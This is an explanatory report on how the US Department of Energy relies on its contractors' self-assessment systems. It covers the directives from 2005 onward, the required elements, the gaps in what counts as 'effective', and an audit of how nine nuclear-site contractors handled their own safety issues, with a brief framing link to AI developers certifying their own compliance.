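# Contractor assurance systems: how the US Department of Energy relies on its laboratories' self-assessment, and what that implies for AI developers certifying themselves

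## Why the Department of Energy asks its contractors to assess themselves

A contractor assurance system is the set of processes a US Department of Energy contractor uses to check its own work, record and correct the problems it finds, and report the results to the department. The department owns research laboratories, nuclear weapons plants and contaminated former production sites, and it pays companies, universities and nonprofits to run or clean up most of them. Since 2005 it has required these contractors to keep an assurance system, and it adjusts its own inspections partly based on how well it thinks each system works.

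Some rules and proposals for artificial intelligence would similarly let developers declare their own compliance. The department's arrangement is older, and auditors have examined it many times, so there is a record of what happens when a government relies on the organizations it oversees to assess themselves.

### Who owns, runs and oversees a site

At a typical national laboratory, the government owns the land, buildings and equipment, while a contractor employs the staff and runs the laboratory day to day under a management and operating contract. According to the Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *970.4402-1 Policy*, part of the government's purchasing rules, the department selects these contractors for their technical and managerial expertise and expects them to use that expertise on federal missions.

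The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the Department of Energy as the largest civilian contracting agency in the government. According to GAO's *Department of Energy's Contract and Project Management* (2019), about 90 percent of the department's annual budget, which totaled $34.5 billion in fiscal 2018, goes to contracts and capital assets.

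Program offices at headquarters fund the work and are responsible for it. The Office of Science funds basic research at laboratories such as Fermilab in Illinois and Jefferson Lab in Virginia. The Office of Environmental Management cleans up 15 sites contaminated by weapons production and nuclear research. GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) reports that this office spends about 95 percent of its annual $8 billion on contracting, and that its contractors employ more than 25,000 people. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separately organized agency inside the department, looks after the nuclear weapons stockpile through eight laboratories and plants. GAO notes that the government owns all eight and contractors operate them. Different program offices can also have work at the same site. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, one contractor runs the laboratory for NNSA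 and another cleans up old waste for Environmental Management.

The department calls the chain of officials responsible for all this work "line management". It runs from the Secretary of Energy through the program offices down to the field office, the department's own staff at the site. Field offices do most of the oversight. Their staff walk through facilities, observe jobs, read documents, sit in on meetings and rate the contractor's performance. Headquarters mainly oversees the field offices, though it may send its own reviewers to a site when something has gone wrong.

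Several bodies outside that chain also provide oversight. The Office of Enterprise Assessments is a headquarters office with no responsibility for the work it inspects. The Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Program* (2026) directs it to evaluate contractors' assurance systems and the federal officials who oversee them. The department's Inspector General audits its programs and investigates fraud, waste and abuse. GAO reports to Congress. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small independent agency, advises the Secretary on safety at nuclear weapons facilities and publishes its recommendations. GAO and the Safety Board are more independent than Enterprise Assessments because they are not part of the department.

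In 1990 GAO put the department's contract management on its High Risk List, which covers federal programs it considers especially vulnerable to fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement, because the department had a poor record of overseeing contractors. GAO removed the Office of Science from the listing in January 2009 after seeing progress there. In 2013 it narrowed the listing again, to NNSA's and Environmental Management's contracts and their projects of $750 million or more. A GAO finding about the department's contractors is therefore more likely to concern weapons or cleanup work than a science laboratory.

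### From inspecting the work to inspecting the system

In a May 2003 audit of security at NNSA's weapons plants and laboratories, GAO found that NNSA had not clearly divided responsibility between headquarters and its sites, that the sites assessed their contractors inconsistently, and that the site offices were short of staff and expertise. It also found that contractors did not always identify the cause of a security problem before planning how to fix it. GAO concluded that NNSA was failing to ensure the comprehensive annual assessments that department policy required. NNSA rejected that conclusion, but GAO stood by it.

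That same year the department was drafting a new approach to oversight for all its contractor-run sites. The "keystone" of the draft policy (Department of Energy, 2003) was "critical and honest self-assessment" by federal and contractor organizations. Line management would review those assessments to test whether they were valid, and an independent office would carry out inspections. The draft came from the department's own independent inspectors, the Office of Independent Oversight and Performance Assurance, who described a move "from transactional oversight to a systems-based approach."

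The arrangement depends on the difference between transactional and systems-based oversight. A federal official doing transactional oversight examines individual pieces of work, such as a purchase, a radiation permit or a crane lift. If a plant makes 2,000 crane lifts a year and the official watches 40 of them, the official learns a good deal about those 40 and can guess about the rest. An official doing systems-based oversight starts with the plant's own program for checking lifts. This official asks who does the checks, whether they know about cranes, whether they watch the lifts or only read the paperwork, what faults they recorded, and whether the repairs held. The official then watches a few lifts to see whether the records match what happens on the floor.

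Systems-based oversight can cover all 2,000 lifts with less federal effort, but it relies on the contractor's own checks. An official who wrongly trusts the contractor's checking program makes an error that affects every lift it covers, while an inspector who misjudges a lift is wrong only about that one.

In a companion notice, also a draft, the Department of Energy (2003) listed what its officials should examine when they judged a contractor's system, including the assessment methods, how often and how deeply the contractor assessed itself, the expertise of its evaluators, and the number and nature of the problems they found. A long list of problems may mean that the site is careless or that its evaluators are thorough. Officials were also to sample completed corrections and confirm that they had worked.

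Under the department's proposal, field offices would still examine contractors' programs down to the level of particular jobs, carry out reviews "for cause" after a worrying event, and assess a facility before it started up or restarted. The notice allowed a field office to cut the routine inspections in between, but only in areas where its manager had found consistently good performance and a rigorous assurance system that had lasted. The office also had to re-evaluate that system periodically.

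### The department's reasons

The reason that best fits the contracting model is that contractors know the work. The government hires them for their expertise, so it makes sense to use that expertise to find problems. Under the draft policy, self-assessment placed responsibility "at the appropriate organizational level." Under the draft notice, workers and first-line supervisors would inspect their own workplaces and review jobs afterward, so that they could settle problems at the lowest practicable level. Contractors also see far more than federal staff can. According to GAO's 2026 audit, one contractor at the Hanford cleanup site in Washington State identified 2,734 issues in fiscal 2024, while the field office tracked 346 for the same contractor.

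Duplicate inspection costs money. A contractor may be inspected by its own assessors, the field office, the program office, the independent inspectors, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Safety Board, and several of them may ask for the same records. Under the 2003 drafts, officials were to consider outside regulators' findings when setting priorities, coordinate with the contractor's own assessments, and carry out some assessments jointly with the contractor. Field offices would do most of the on-site work on behalf of headquarters to avoid redundancy. The drafts contain no estimate of the savings, and the size of the burden that federal inspection imposes has been disputed ever since.

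The department has few federal staff to oversee its contractors. The directives mostly express this as a concern for efficiency, but audits document the shortage. GAO found staffing gaps at NNSA site offices in 2003, and they had not closed fifteen years later, when a federal personnel study found the agency understaffed in every function and recommended more people than the legal cap on its workforce allowed. The shortage is worse at Environmental Management, where staff fell from 1,272 to 856 between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, leaving 45 percent of positions vacant, according to *GAO* (2026), an account of a separate audit in the trade magazine Nuclear News. That leaves roughly one federal employee for every 29 of the 25,000 contractor employees, and many of those federal employees do jobs other than inspection. These recent figures cannot explain a choice the department made two decades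 ago, but they suggest that going back to inspecting transactions would now be very hard, at least in the cleanup program.

The contractors had their own purpose for these systems. In January 2010 a working group of the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), an association of the department's contractors, described what its members had learned from designing them. Its paper, *Elements of a Contractor Assurance System*, proposed merging contractor management, contractor governance and federal oversight into "a single comprehensive site performance management system." On that view, the assurance system is primarily a tool for running the site well, and the government's oversight draws on the same information.

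### The directives from 2005 to 2016

The department turned the drafts into a formal policy in June 2005 and on September 15 issued Order 226.1 to carry it out. The order was meant to let federal officials inspect more selectively, but the department also had to reassure the Safety Board, which had issued a formal recommendation, 2004-1, on the oversight of complex, high-hazard nuclear operations. In October the Department of Energy (2005) sent the Board the new order to fulfill one of the commitments it had made in response.

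In its 2003 draft, the department wrote that field offices' assessments "will be reduced" as officials gained confidence in a contractor's system. In the 2005 order, it wrote that officials "may" reduce them to reflect sustained good performance, and may also increase them after poor performance or an accident. Officials always had to keep a minimum baseline of federal oversight, including enough assessments carried out without the contractor. The draft would have had officials agree in advance with the contractor on the criteria for judging its system, but the order simply told line management to establish them.

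Order 226.1 also split oversight into four parts, one more than the draft: the contractor's assurance system, the field office, headquarters line management and the independent inspectors. Separating headquarters from the field made it clear that someone had to check the field offices' oversight. For the most dangerous nuclear work, the department added Central Technical Authorities, senior officials who monitor whether safety requirements are adequate and whether sites meet them. Contractors had to cover business operations as well as safety, security, cybersecurity and emergency management, and submit a description of their system for federal approval every year.

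The Department of Energy (2007) replaced this with Order 226.1A on July 31, 2007. The new order dropped the yearly approval and had the head of the field office approve the contractor's description. It also removed business operations from its scope, though its definitions still mentioned them. It required more of the federal side, since headquarters and the field offices now both had to prepare written oversight plans and annual schedules of their assessments. Jefferson Lab's *Implementation of DOE Oversight Policy* (2008), a status sheet from March 2008, shows how this worked at a science laboratory. The local federal site office had approved the contractor's assurance program in November 2007, and in the two years before the sheet appeared, reviewers had looked at subjects including accelerator controls, hoisting and rigging, and fire protection.

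In Order 226.1B, approved on April 25, 2011, the Department of Energy (2011) cut its requirements for contractors from the nine pages of 2007 to three. It kept six required elements and largely let each contractor decide how to meet them, which was close to what the 2003 drafters had wanted when they asked for directives that specified what to accomplish rather than how. A contractor now needed approval only for the initial description of its system and afterward had to give notice of significant changes. Federal officials had to tailor their oversight to the effectiveness of the contractor's system, the hazards of the site and the degree of risk. The 2011 text dropped the explicit sentence about a minimum baseline, but GAO's 2026 audit finds that the department's regulations and directives still require Environmental Management to maintain one, and to check safety controls at nuclear facilities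 however strong the contractor's system may be.

The 2011 order also specifies which contractors have to comply. Every contract to manage and operate a facility that the department owns or leases must include the full requirements, and other contracts that contain certain clauses on security, classification or safety must include the applicable ones. As a result, cleanup contractors have assurance systems of the same general design as the laboratories do, even though their work is very different from running a physics laboratory.

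On August 9, 2016, the Department of Energy's *Policy for Federal Oversight and Contractor Assurance Systems* (2016), numbered Policy 226.2, extended assurance systems to business and financial matters. The department presented this as an expansion of scope, though its own order had already covered business operations between 2005 and 2007. The policy also allowed the corporate parent, the company or companies behind the contractor, to use the system to assess how its subsidiary was doing. It is warmer in tone than the documents before it. The department named "trust, accountability, integrity, and respect" as the foundations of the work and wanted federal officials to draw on information from effective contractor systems "wherever appropriate."

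In May 2022, after a delay of nearly six years, the Department of Energy amended Order 226.1B (Department of Energy, 2011) to add business and financial systems and to name the Office of Enterprise Assessments as the independent overseer. The amended order no longer applies everywhere. The Office of Nuclear Energy adopted its own version in August 2025, and Fermilab removed 226.1B from its contract the same month.

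### The conflict of interest

The department grades contractors by records that they keep themselves. Under the 2005 order, contractors had to analyze the results of their assurance systems and report them to the department in support of the formal evaluation of the contract. That evaluation helps decide the award fee, the part of a contractor's pay that depends on its rating. In 2003 the department had told field offices to make sure that poor performance in safety, security or emergency management had "significant negative consequences" for the rating and the fee. So a manager who records a serious problem may be giving the department a reason to pay the company less.

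Federal reliance on the system adds to this. Officials may inspect a contractor less if they conclude that it assesses itself well, and they base that conclusion partly on the contractor's own findings. A contractor that hid problems could therefore gain both a better rating and fewer inspections.

Federal line managers also have a stake, because they are responsible for finishing the cleanup projects and weapons programs they oversee, and a stopped job counts against them as well as the contractor. The department therefore has inspectors outside the management chain, but it planned from the start for them to work by selective sampling. The 2003 notice describes their program as "not intended to be comprehensive" and tells them to consider the record of line oversight and contractor self-assessment when deciding how deeply to look.

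Contractors also have reasons to record their faults. An unrecorded fault can lead to an accident, which stops work and harms the contractor far more than a poor mark. Contractors that report their own violations of nuclear safety rules can receive lighter penalties. The department also requires contractors to have some assessments done by people who have authority and are independent of the managers whose work they review, and to provide channels, such as hotlines, through which workers can raise concerns. It has encouraged audits and certification by outside parties, but only to supplement the contractor's own system.

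## What an assurance system must contain

The Department of Energy (DOE) lists what an assurance system must contain in the Contractor Requirements Document, a three-page attachment to Order 226.1B. The body of the order binds federal officials, and the attachment binds a contractor only after a contracting officer, the federal official with authority to change a contract, has written it into that company's contract.

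The system must produce evidence, for both the department's managers and the contractor's, that people are working safely, securely and in compliance with requirements, that the contractor is identifying and managing risks, and that its controls are effective and efficient. It must cover safety, health, the environment, security, cybersecurity, emergency management and, since the 2022 amendment, business and financial systems. The contractor must evaluate its subcontractors' work as well as its own, and pass the requirements on to them as far as its own compliance depends on it.

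### The six elements

The department describes most of the six elements in a sentence or two. Inspectors from the Office of Enterprise Assessments work from a much longer guide, DOE's *Contractor Assurance System Criteria and Review Approach Document* (2026), which gives a better idea of what each element involves. As an example, suppose a laboratory has several hundred lifting slings, the straps that attach a load to a crane, and some are past their inspection dates.

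The contractor should find the overdue slings through self-assessment. Its assessments must be "rigorous, risk-informed, and credible," and must cover work that could have severe consequences. Inspectors check whether the contractor chose the subjects and frequency of its assessments through a formal analysis of factors such as risk, legal requirements, past performance and trends. The assessments range from a manager's walk through a workshop to a review of a whole program, and inspectors want the contractor to spend much of the assessment time watching work and looking at equipment. The assessments produce documented deficiencies, which go to the managers responsible for the work.

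Issues management covers deficiencies from every source, including federal inspectors and accident investigations. The contractor gives each issue a significance level. For a high-significance issue, the contractor's managers must complete a causal analysis, carry out corrective actions that address the causes, and have trained people do an effectiveness review. They must also document all of this and track it to completion. One sling overdue for inspection would probably rank low, and the record would be closed once somebody inspected it. Eighty overdue slings might mean that nobody is tracking the dates, which is why the department wants contractors to capture deficiencies "individually and collectively." The contractor reports trends to its senior managers in enough technical detail for them to act before a trend becomes a serious problem. Inspectors look for issues that the contractor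 has ranked too low, since those may never get a causal analysis.

The contractor must also give workers ways to report problems and suggest improvements, such as hotlines, suggestion forms and input from labor organizations. The same element covers lessons learned from earlier work. These measures should help the contractor plan jobs and identify hazards better. No other element mentions workers, and the department does not specify who must read what they report.

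Managers use metrics and targets to track all this activity. The contractor has to compare its main functions with those of other department contractors, industry and research institutions. In its 2010 paper, EFCOG, the contractors' association, recommended measuring both outcomes and the leading indicators that managers need to watch to improve them. For lifting, the outcome might be the number of dropped loads in a year, and a leading indicator might be the share of slings past their inspection dates. EFCOG wanted both the department and the contractor's governing body to see the results. The order prescribes no particular metric, so the contractor largely chooses its own, apart from the performance measures that the department writes into the contract.

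The contractor also needs a way to check that its assurance processes work. At the laboratory with the slings, a reviewer from another division could look for overdue slings that earlier assessments had missed. Contractors may use third-party audits, peer reviews, independent assessments and external certification, but only "to complement, but not replace, internal assurance systems." A laboratory certified under ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, therefore still has to look for faults in its own environmental work between the auditor's visits.

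However, inspectors accept the contractor's own independent assessors, so a contractor could meet this requirement without anyone outside the company, other than the department, examining its system.

The remaining element is communication with the contracting officer, which must be "timely and appropriate" and include electronic access to assurance information. This communication draws on the findings, trends and metrics from the rest of the system, but the department does not list which of them the contractor has to send without being asked.

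### Approval, changes and access to data

Before the department relies on an assurance system, the contractor must send the contracting officer a description that defines the system's processes, key activities and accountabilities, along with an implementation plan if one is needed. The head of the field office approves the description.

Later changes need only advance notice, and only if they are "significant," a word the department has not defined. One line in the 2026 inspection guide still directs inspectors to check whether the contractor submits a revised description for approval every year, though Order 226.1B does not require yearly submission.

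The contractor must also document its assurance data and keep it readily available to the department. Inspectors check that federal line managers have "unfettered access" to it. The contractor compiles and reports its analyzed results when the contracting officer requests them, for instance to support a contract evaluation. An official who never requested the results could still open the raw records, but at a site like Hanford that would mean reading thousands of issues a year.

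### What the department must do

The order also requires federal field offices to write plans and schedules for their own assessments and for their reviews of the contractor's self-assessment. They must base their evaluations on what staff learn from day-to-day contact with the site, assessments of particular facilities and programs, and assessments of the assurance system itself. Reviewing only the contractor's system would therefore not satisfy the order.

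The department must also keep enough technical capability and knowledge of each site to make informed decisions about hazards and risks. An official who does not understand rigging, for example, cannot tell a thorough assessment of slings from a superficial one. Headquarters sets qualification standards for oversight staff, and the Central Technical Authorities periodically review whether the department has enough qualified people to carry out its nuclear safety responsibilities. The staff shortage at Environmental Management presumably makes it hard to maintain this capability there.

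Line managers must set performance expectations through the contract, normally every year, so the contractor knows what they will judge it on. When federal reviewers find a serious problem, the department must treat it much as a contractor would, with a causal analysis, corrective actions and an effectiveness review.

Officials must tailor oversight to the assurance system's effectiveness and to hazard and risk, with extra emphasis on work that could have severe consequences. These factors can conflict. At a plutonium facility with an excellent assurance system, the quality of the system is a reason for less federal inspection and the plutonium is a reason for more. The department gives no method for weighing one against the other, and does not specify how effective a system must be before a field office should drop a particular inspection.

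### Jefferson Lab in 2008

Jefferson Lab's 2008 status sheet shows what this looked like at one physics laboratory under the 2007 version of the order. The department's site office reviewed the assurance system of the laboratory's contractor, Jefferson Science Associates, in October 2007 and approved the program the next month.

The sheet also lists reviews of particular subjects between September 2006 and March 2008. Besides hoisting and fire protection, they covered environmental management, work in confined or oxygen-deficient spaces, and compliance with an electrical safety standard. The site office was therefore still examining specific hazards while it assessed the whole system. Its staff also joined the contractor's own surveillances and investigations, and it kept an annual schedule that fed into a wider one for the Office of Science.

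The site office reported results to Office of Science headquarters through calls every two weeks, monthly video conferences, quarterly meetings and a quarterly safety report. The one concern it recorded about its own work was that its staff needed training on the latest revision of their oversight procedure.

The sheet covers the federal side and does not list the contractor's committees or metrics. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, another Office of Science laboratory, has published a little about the contractor's side. Its *Crosswalk of IT and Cyber Directives and Contract Clauses* is a table that links each information technology or cybersecurity directive in the laboratory's contract to an account of how staff carry it out. An official can look up the department's cybersecurity order in the table, read the laboratory's account of how it implements the order, and then check whether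 the practice matches.

### The missing definition of "effective"

The department defines four terms in Order 226.1B: assurance systems, DOE oversight, site programs and site management systems. It does not define "effective," although the contractor's controls must be effective, field offices must judge whether the assurance system is effective, and the amount of federal oversight depends partly on that judgment. The closest it comes to a definition is an instruction to evaluate systems for "effectiveness of performance (including compliance with requirements)." Effectiveness therefore includes compliance and presumably something more, but the department does not say what.

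It also leaves "rigorous," "credible," "timely" and "higher significance" undefined. There is a reasonable case for letting the contractor define some of these, because a physics laboratory and a weapons plant face different hazards, and a deadline that suits one could be too slow or needlessly strict for the other. The case is weaker for "effective," because federal officials themselves apply that standard when they decide how much to rely on a contractor.

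The department's 2007 order came closer to setting a test. It required officials to use objective criteria when judging an assurance system, according to Jefferson Lab's status sheet. The site office reported meeting this requirement with a formal assessment plan, but such a plan may list what reviewers will examine without specifying what counts as a pass. The department dropped the requirement for objective criteria from its 2011 order, and in August 2026 GAO found that neither the department nor its cleanup office had defined effectiveness or set criteria for it.

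The inspection guide does not fill this gap. It lists dozens of questions, many about whether a process is "effective" or "adequate," but inspectors must decide for themselves what meets those standards.

### The Office of Science's contract clause

The Office of Science uses different wording for its laboratories. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Conformed Prime Contract Through Modification 1293* (2023) includes a September 2009 clause requiring an assurance system with ten attributes. The contractor, UT-Battelle, belongs to the University of Tennessee and Battelle Memorial Institute. An earlier list of directives for UT-Battelle included Order 226.1A, the 2007 version.

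The inspection guide cites a January 2010 memorandum from the Office of Science's deputy director for field operations as the basis for treating the clause as an approved equivalent to the contractor requirements of Order 226.1A. When the department replaced that order with 226.1B in 2011, it kept existing equivalencies in force. In 2025, DOE put the same text into its *Section H Special Contract Requirements* for bidders on the Jefferson Lab contract.

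The Department of Energy's separate order for the Office of Nuclear Energy's facilities keeps the six elements but relaxes the rules around them.

| | Order 226.1B | Office of Science clause | Office of Nuclear Energy order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the system | The contractor | The contractor's board of directors or an equivalent body | The contractor |
| Outside audits | Optional, and cannot replace internal assurance | Optional, with no such limit | Optional, and cannot replace internal assurance |
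| Problems | Ranking, with causal analysis, correction and an effectiveness review for serious issues | Correction of negative trends before they become significant issues | Same as 226.1B |
| Channels for workers | Required | Not mentioned | Required |
| Initial description | Department approves it | Department approves it | Contractor "should" submit it for review |
| Notice of significant changes | Required in advance | Required in advance | Not mentioned |
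| Grounds for adjusting oversight | Effectiveness of the system, hazards and risk | Whether the system is operating effectively | Same as 226.1B |

The clause has fewer rules on what happens after a contractor finds a problem. A science laboratory could satisfy it without ranking issues by significance or checking later that corrections worked. Other requirements may make up for some of this, since the contracts also include safety provisions, and Fermilab's includes the department's quality assurance order.

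The clause is stricter than Order 226.1B about who is in charge. Under the order, a contractor's managers could run the whole system themselves, but the Office of Science gives a role to a board above them. At Oak Ridge, the board has its own reason to look for problems because the contractor's parent organizations guarantee the contractor's performance. Parent organizations also bear part of the board's cost, at least under the Jefferson Lab terms, where the government does not reimburse board members' pay.

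The clause allows federal officials to change their oversight when the contracting officer determines that the system "is or is not operating effectively." It does not mention hazard or risk as reasons for a change or define "effectively." Still, Oak Ridge's contract allows any department employee to stop work that presents an imminent danger, whatever officials think of the assurance system.

The officials who wrote the 2011 order probably borrowed from the clause, because much of the wording matches, including the passages on benchmarking and on communication with the contracting officer. Despite the equivalency, the contract for Fermilab, a science laboratory, included Order 226.1B until August 19, 2025. The laboratory's list of directives gives no reason for the order's removal.

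### Whether Order 226.1B is still in force

The department began a broad revision of its directives in 2026. *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), its August 13 announcement of the first results, presents the revision as a way to give scientists more time for research "while preserving strong oversight." Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reports that the department revised or cancelled about 58 directives in this first phase, including 34 in the laboratory's contract. The laboratory's Institutional Contractor Assurance Office is managing the resulting changes to its policies and training. Neither source names the individual orders, so it is unclear from them whether 226.1B was included.

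The Department of Energy does not appear to have replaced Order 226.1B. Its revised order on independent oversight, dated August 5, 2026, still refers to Order 226.1 for the rules on assurance systems, but it cites the "current version," which could also mean a new one. Fermilab added more than twenty directives to its contract on August 18, and none was a successor to 226.1B. That is weak evidence, because Fermilab had dropped the order a year earlier and would have had little reason to add a new version.

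Even if the department canceled the order, its attachment would still bind each contractor whose contract contains it until the parties modified that contract.

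## How contractors find, rank and correct their own problems

From fiscal 2019 through 2023, inspectors from the Office of Enterprise Assessments examined how well nine contractors found, ranked and corrected their own safety problems. The U.S. Department of Energy (2024) published the results in April 2024.

The inspectors reviewed 3,898 issues and found fault with how the contractors had handled 1,024 of them, or about one in four. That share ranged from 7 percent at one contractor to 56 percent at another.

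| Site | Contractor | Kind of site | Program office | Inspection report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Los Alamos National Security | Weapons laboratory | NNSA | April 2019 |
| Hanford waste treatment plant | Bechtel National | Cleanup | Environmental Management | November 2019 |
| Savannah River | Savannah River Nuclear Solutions | Cleanup and nuclear materials | Environmental Management | November 2020 |
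| Nevada National Security Site | Mission Support and Test Services | Weapons test site | NNSA | December 2020 |
| Hanford waste tanks | Washington River Protection Solutions | Cleanup | Environmental Management | December 2021 |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Battelle Energy Alliance | Nuclear energy laboratory | Nuclear Energy | May 2022 |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | UT-Battelle | Science laboratory | Science | September 2022 |
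| Y-12 | Consolidated Nuclear Security | Weapons plant | NNSA | December 2022 |
| Lawrence Livermore | Lawrence Livermore National Security | Weapons laboratory | NNSA | April 2023 |

All nine contractors manage high-hazard nuclear facilities, so the results may not apply to a physics laboratory such as Fermilab. Oak Ridge was the only Office of Science site, and the inspectors had too little data to compare the program offices.

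The inspectors counted an issue as inadequately managed if its handling broke a department directive in the contract, the contractor's approved quality assurance program, an industry standard the contractor had promised to follow, or the contractor's own procedures. A contractor with demanding procedures could therefore fail more often than one with lax ones. The inspectors also worked from records, so an unrecorded problem could not count against the contractor.

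Results varied by subject. The inspectors faulted how contractors handled 101 of 143 emergency management issues at Idaho and 65 of 100 fire protection issues at Livermore, the only sites where they sampled those subjects. They also faulted 37 percent of cases involving hazardous energy control, which means making sure, before someone works on equipment, that it is off and cannot restart. For conduct of operations, the discipline with which operators follow procedures and run a facility, they faulted 36 percent of 992 cases at six contractors. For maintenance of safety equipment, they faulted only 11 percent. The issues that contractors handled badly also tended to be the complex ones and near misses to serious accidents, so the three-in-four average overstates how well contractors handled the issues that matter most.

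### Getting an issue into the system

At a contractor the inspectors do not name, a falling object could easily have killed someone. The contractor recorded the near miss, though some problems go unrecorded.

Workers are often the first to see a problem, but at five of the nine contractors, non-supervisory staff identified few or none of the recorded issues. Three contractors gave these workers little or no training or instruction on how to enter an issue, and the workers made less than 5 percent of the entries there. One site required several days of detailed training before people could enter issues. Others had no way for workers who rarely used the contractor's internal website to enter them. Three contractors let only designated staff make entries, and those staff could filter out a worker's concern before anyone else reviewed it. Order 226.1B requires contractors to give workers channels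 for reporting problems, but the inspectors found no directive that requires workers to take part in identifying issues.

At Idaho, staff knew about some problems but never entered them in the system. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of the Battelle Energy Alliance, LLC Management of Safety Issues* (2022), laboratory staff had not entered 62 faults in the control system of a reactor that makes images with neutrons. Four of the faults had shut the reactor down. The facility's safety analysis did not rely on that control system, but without entries, nobody had to work out why the faults kept happening. The laboratory's emergency staff also failed to enter about 70 issues from exercises, annual reviews and real events, including one event in which employees had violated directions to take shelter.

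A contractor can also record a problem under a label that carries no obligation to fix it. Staff at four contractors logged hundreds of violations as optional improvements, lessons learned or suggestions, and in many cases the contractor acted late or not at all. At Idaho, staff wrongly classed about half of the 89 observations from one assessment as suggestions, which get no significance level. The inspectors thought this might be partly because the laboratory's procedures did not clearly distinguish suggestions from issues. They did not accuse anyone of hiding violations, but the mislabelling had much the same effect because nobody has to correct a suggestion.

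Two contractors left widespread problems in their nuclear training and qualification programs unresolved for years and did not determine whether unqualified people had done work that affected safety. During the inspection at Idaho, the laboratory paused work while it checked whether they had. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of the Training and Qualification Program* (2024) reports that inspectors returned in May and June 2024 to follow up.

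Some issues also reach the system late. Several contractors entered the issues raised by a fact-finding report only after issuing it, typically a month after the event. Two left issues in draft for up to a year. The inspectors compared these contractors with commercial nuclear power plants and the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, which looks after the Navy's reactors. Both expect staff to enter an issue within a day of finding it.

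### Ranking the issue

Each issue a contractor enters is given a significance level by the responsible manager, a board of experts, or a quality specialist whose decisions a board reviews. The nine contractors used four to six levels, which determine how much analysis and follow-up an issue gets.

The unnamed contractor ranked the falling-object near miss lower than its own procedure required. The procedure called for a root cause analysis, the most thorough kind of inquiry, after a near miss to a fatality, but the contractor's staff did only a less rigorous apparent cause analysis. Within three months, while staff were still working on that analysis, falling objects caused two more near misses to fatalities, and the contractor ranked both too low as well.

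The inspectors concluded that the contractor could have prevented the later near misses by ranking the first one properly and then promptly finding and correcting its cause. Ranking alone would probably not have been enough, because these contractors typically took more than a year to document a root cause analysis and the next two objects fell within three months. Temporary precautions, such as keeping people out from under overhead work, might have protected workers in the meantime, but missing or inadequate temporary precautions were among the most common faults inspectors found in how contractors handled operations and hazardous energy issues.

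The inspectors traced many low rankings to a habit of judging issues by the harm they caused instead of the harm they could have caused. In one example, which may be the same event, a falling object hit a worker, who escaped serious injury. The contractor called this an "adverse condition" rather than a "serious adverse condition." Nothing had kept the worker from standing a few inches closer, where the blow would probably have been fatal.

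Contractors followed their own ranking procedures for more than 90 percent of the issues reviewed. Most issues are minor, though, so a contractor that ranked every issue as minor would also get most of them right. Six contractors ranked up to 17 percent of their issues too low or gave low ranks to some issues with potentially serious consequences. Some contractors had not used their highest level for several years, although they had issues that met its criteria.

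The criteria were often too narrow. Some contractors required their most rigorous methods only after a death or after frequent injuries that led to long hospital stays. They could follow their procedures exactly and still not look closely at an accident that almost killed someone.

Federal field offices could have caught the low rankings, but the inspectors found that they rarely did and often agreed with them. An outside audit can miss them too. In 2022 the department's Inspector General reviewed all 40 issues that Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, had ranked as high-significance between fiscal 2017 and March 2021. With few exceptions, the laboratory had documented their causes and corrected them. But when the Office of Enterprise Assessments sampled lower-ranked issues there for its 2019 report, it found uncorrected problems and corrective actions that were often years late. It also found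 that the laboratory had ranked too few issues as high-significance, less than 1 percent of the total. An audit of only the top-ranked issues can't show whether a contractor ranked other issues too low.

### Finding the cause

Eight of the nine contractors determined the causes of only 1 to 23 percent of their reviewed issues. Consolidated Nuclear Security, which ran the Y-12 weapons plant, was the exception. It expected the person responsible for any issue to at least use judgment to identify the cause and plan a correction that would make the issue much less likely to recur.

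It is unclear to what extent the other eight were breaking the rules. The department's quality assurance order requires contractors to identify "the causes of problems" without limiting this to serious ones. However, Order 226.1B and the industry standard that most of the contractors follow for nuclear work require a causal analysis only for more significant problems. Nearly all the responsible program and field offices had approved quality programs that did not apply the requirement to lesser problems, so the department's inspectors were partly criticizing a practice that its line managers had accepted.

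A low percentage may also be reasonable, since not every missing label needs a causal analysis. The naval program corrects some minor issues without one, but its sites still analyze the causes of about a third to a half of their issues, compared with at most 23 percent at the eight contractors.

Other findings from the same study are harder to excuse. Six contractors had done no root cause analyses in five years, despite having significant or complex issues, whereas commercial nuclear plants do one or two a year. Six contractors had also not determined why 90 systems or components had been unable to perform safety functions. The facilities' approved safety analyses relied on those functions, so the causes mattered however the contractors had ranked the failures.

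Some of the contractors' analyses were of little use because some staff only restated the problem as its cause or entered a code from a standard list. For example, giving the cause of a missed inspection as "the inspection was not performed" does not explain why it was missed, so it is little help in preventing another.

Slow analysis also meant that workers faced the same hazard for longer. The contractors commonly took months to document an apparent cause analysis. Nuclear power plants typically take 30 days for an apparent cause analysis and 30 to 60 days for a root cause analysis. Naval sites finish 80 percent of their causal analyses within a day of finding the issue. When a naval event is serious enough to report to headquarters, the site has 10 days to send an initial report with causes and corrective actions, even if the full analysis is still underway. The first actions may only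 be temporary ones that make it safe to resume work. A similar rule might have helped the contractor with the falling objects, because managers would have had to add some protection before the analysis was finished.

### Correcting and closing the issue

Most corrective actions fixed the immediate fault but not its cause. For example, a contractor might brief its current staff on a mistake without changing the training, so later hires would not learn about it. Sometimes the only action was to evaluate a procedure, and nobody followed up on the results. Most contractors closed about 7 percent of issues with no corrective action. Contractors also closed issues by assuming that the correction for a similar problem would cover them, but inspectors found several cases where the two problems had different causes.

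The contractors reported and acted on about 90 percent of the reviewed issues in good time. Among the rest, two contractors left problems with fire protection systems unresolved for more than 10 years. Five contractors allowed staff to extend deadlines repeatedly with little or no justification, or without a more senior manager's approval. Nuclear plants aim to complete corrections within six months or, if they can justify the delay, during the next refueling shutdown.

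Some contractors also measured delays in ways that hid the worst ones. Suppose a contractor has 100 open issues, 99 of them 60 days old and one 10 years old. The average age is about 96 days, which looks acceptable, and a manager who sees only that number won't know about the old issue. Other contractors counted overdue actions, but this count leaves out late actions whose deadlines have been extended.

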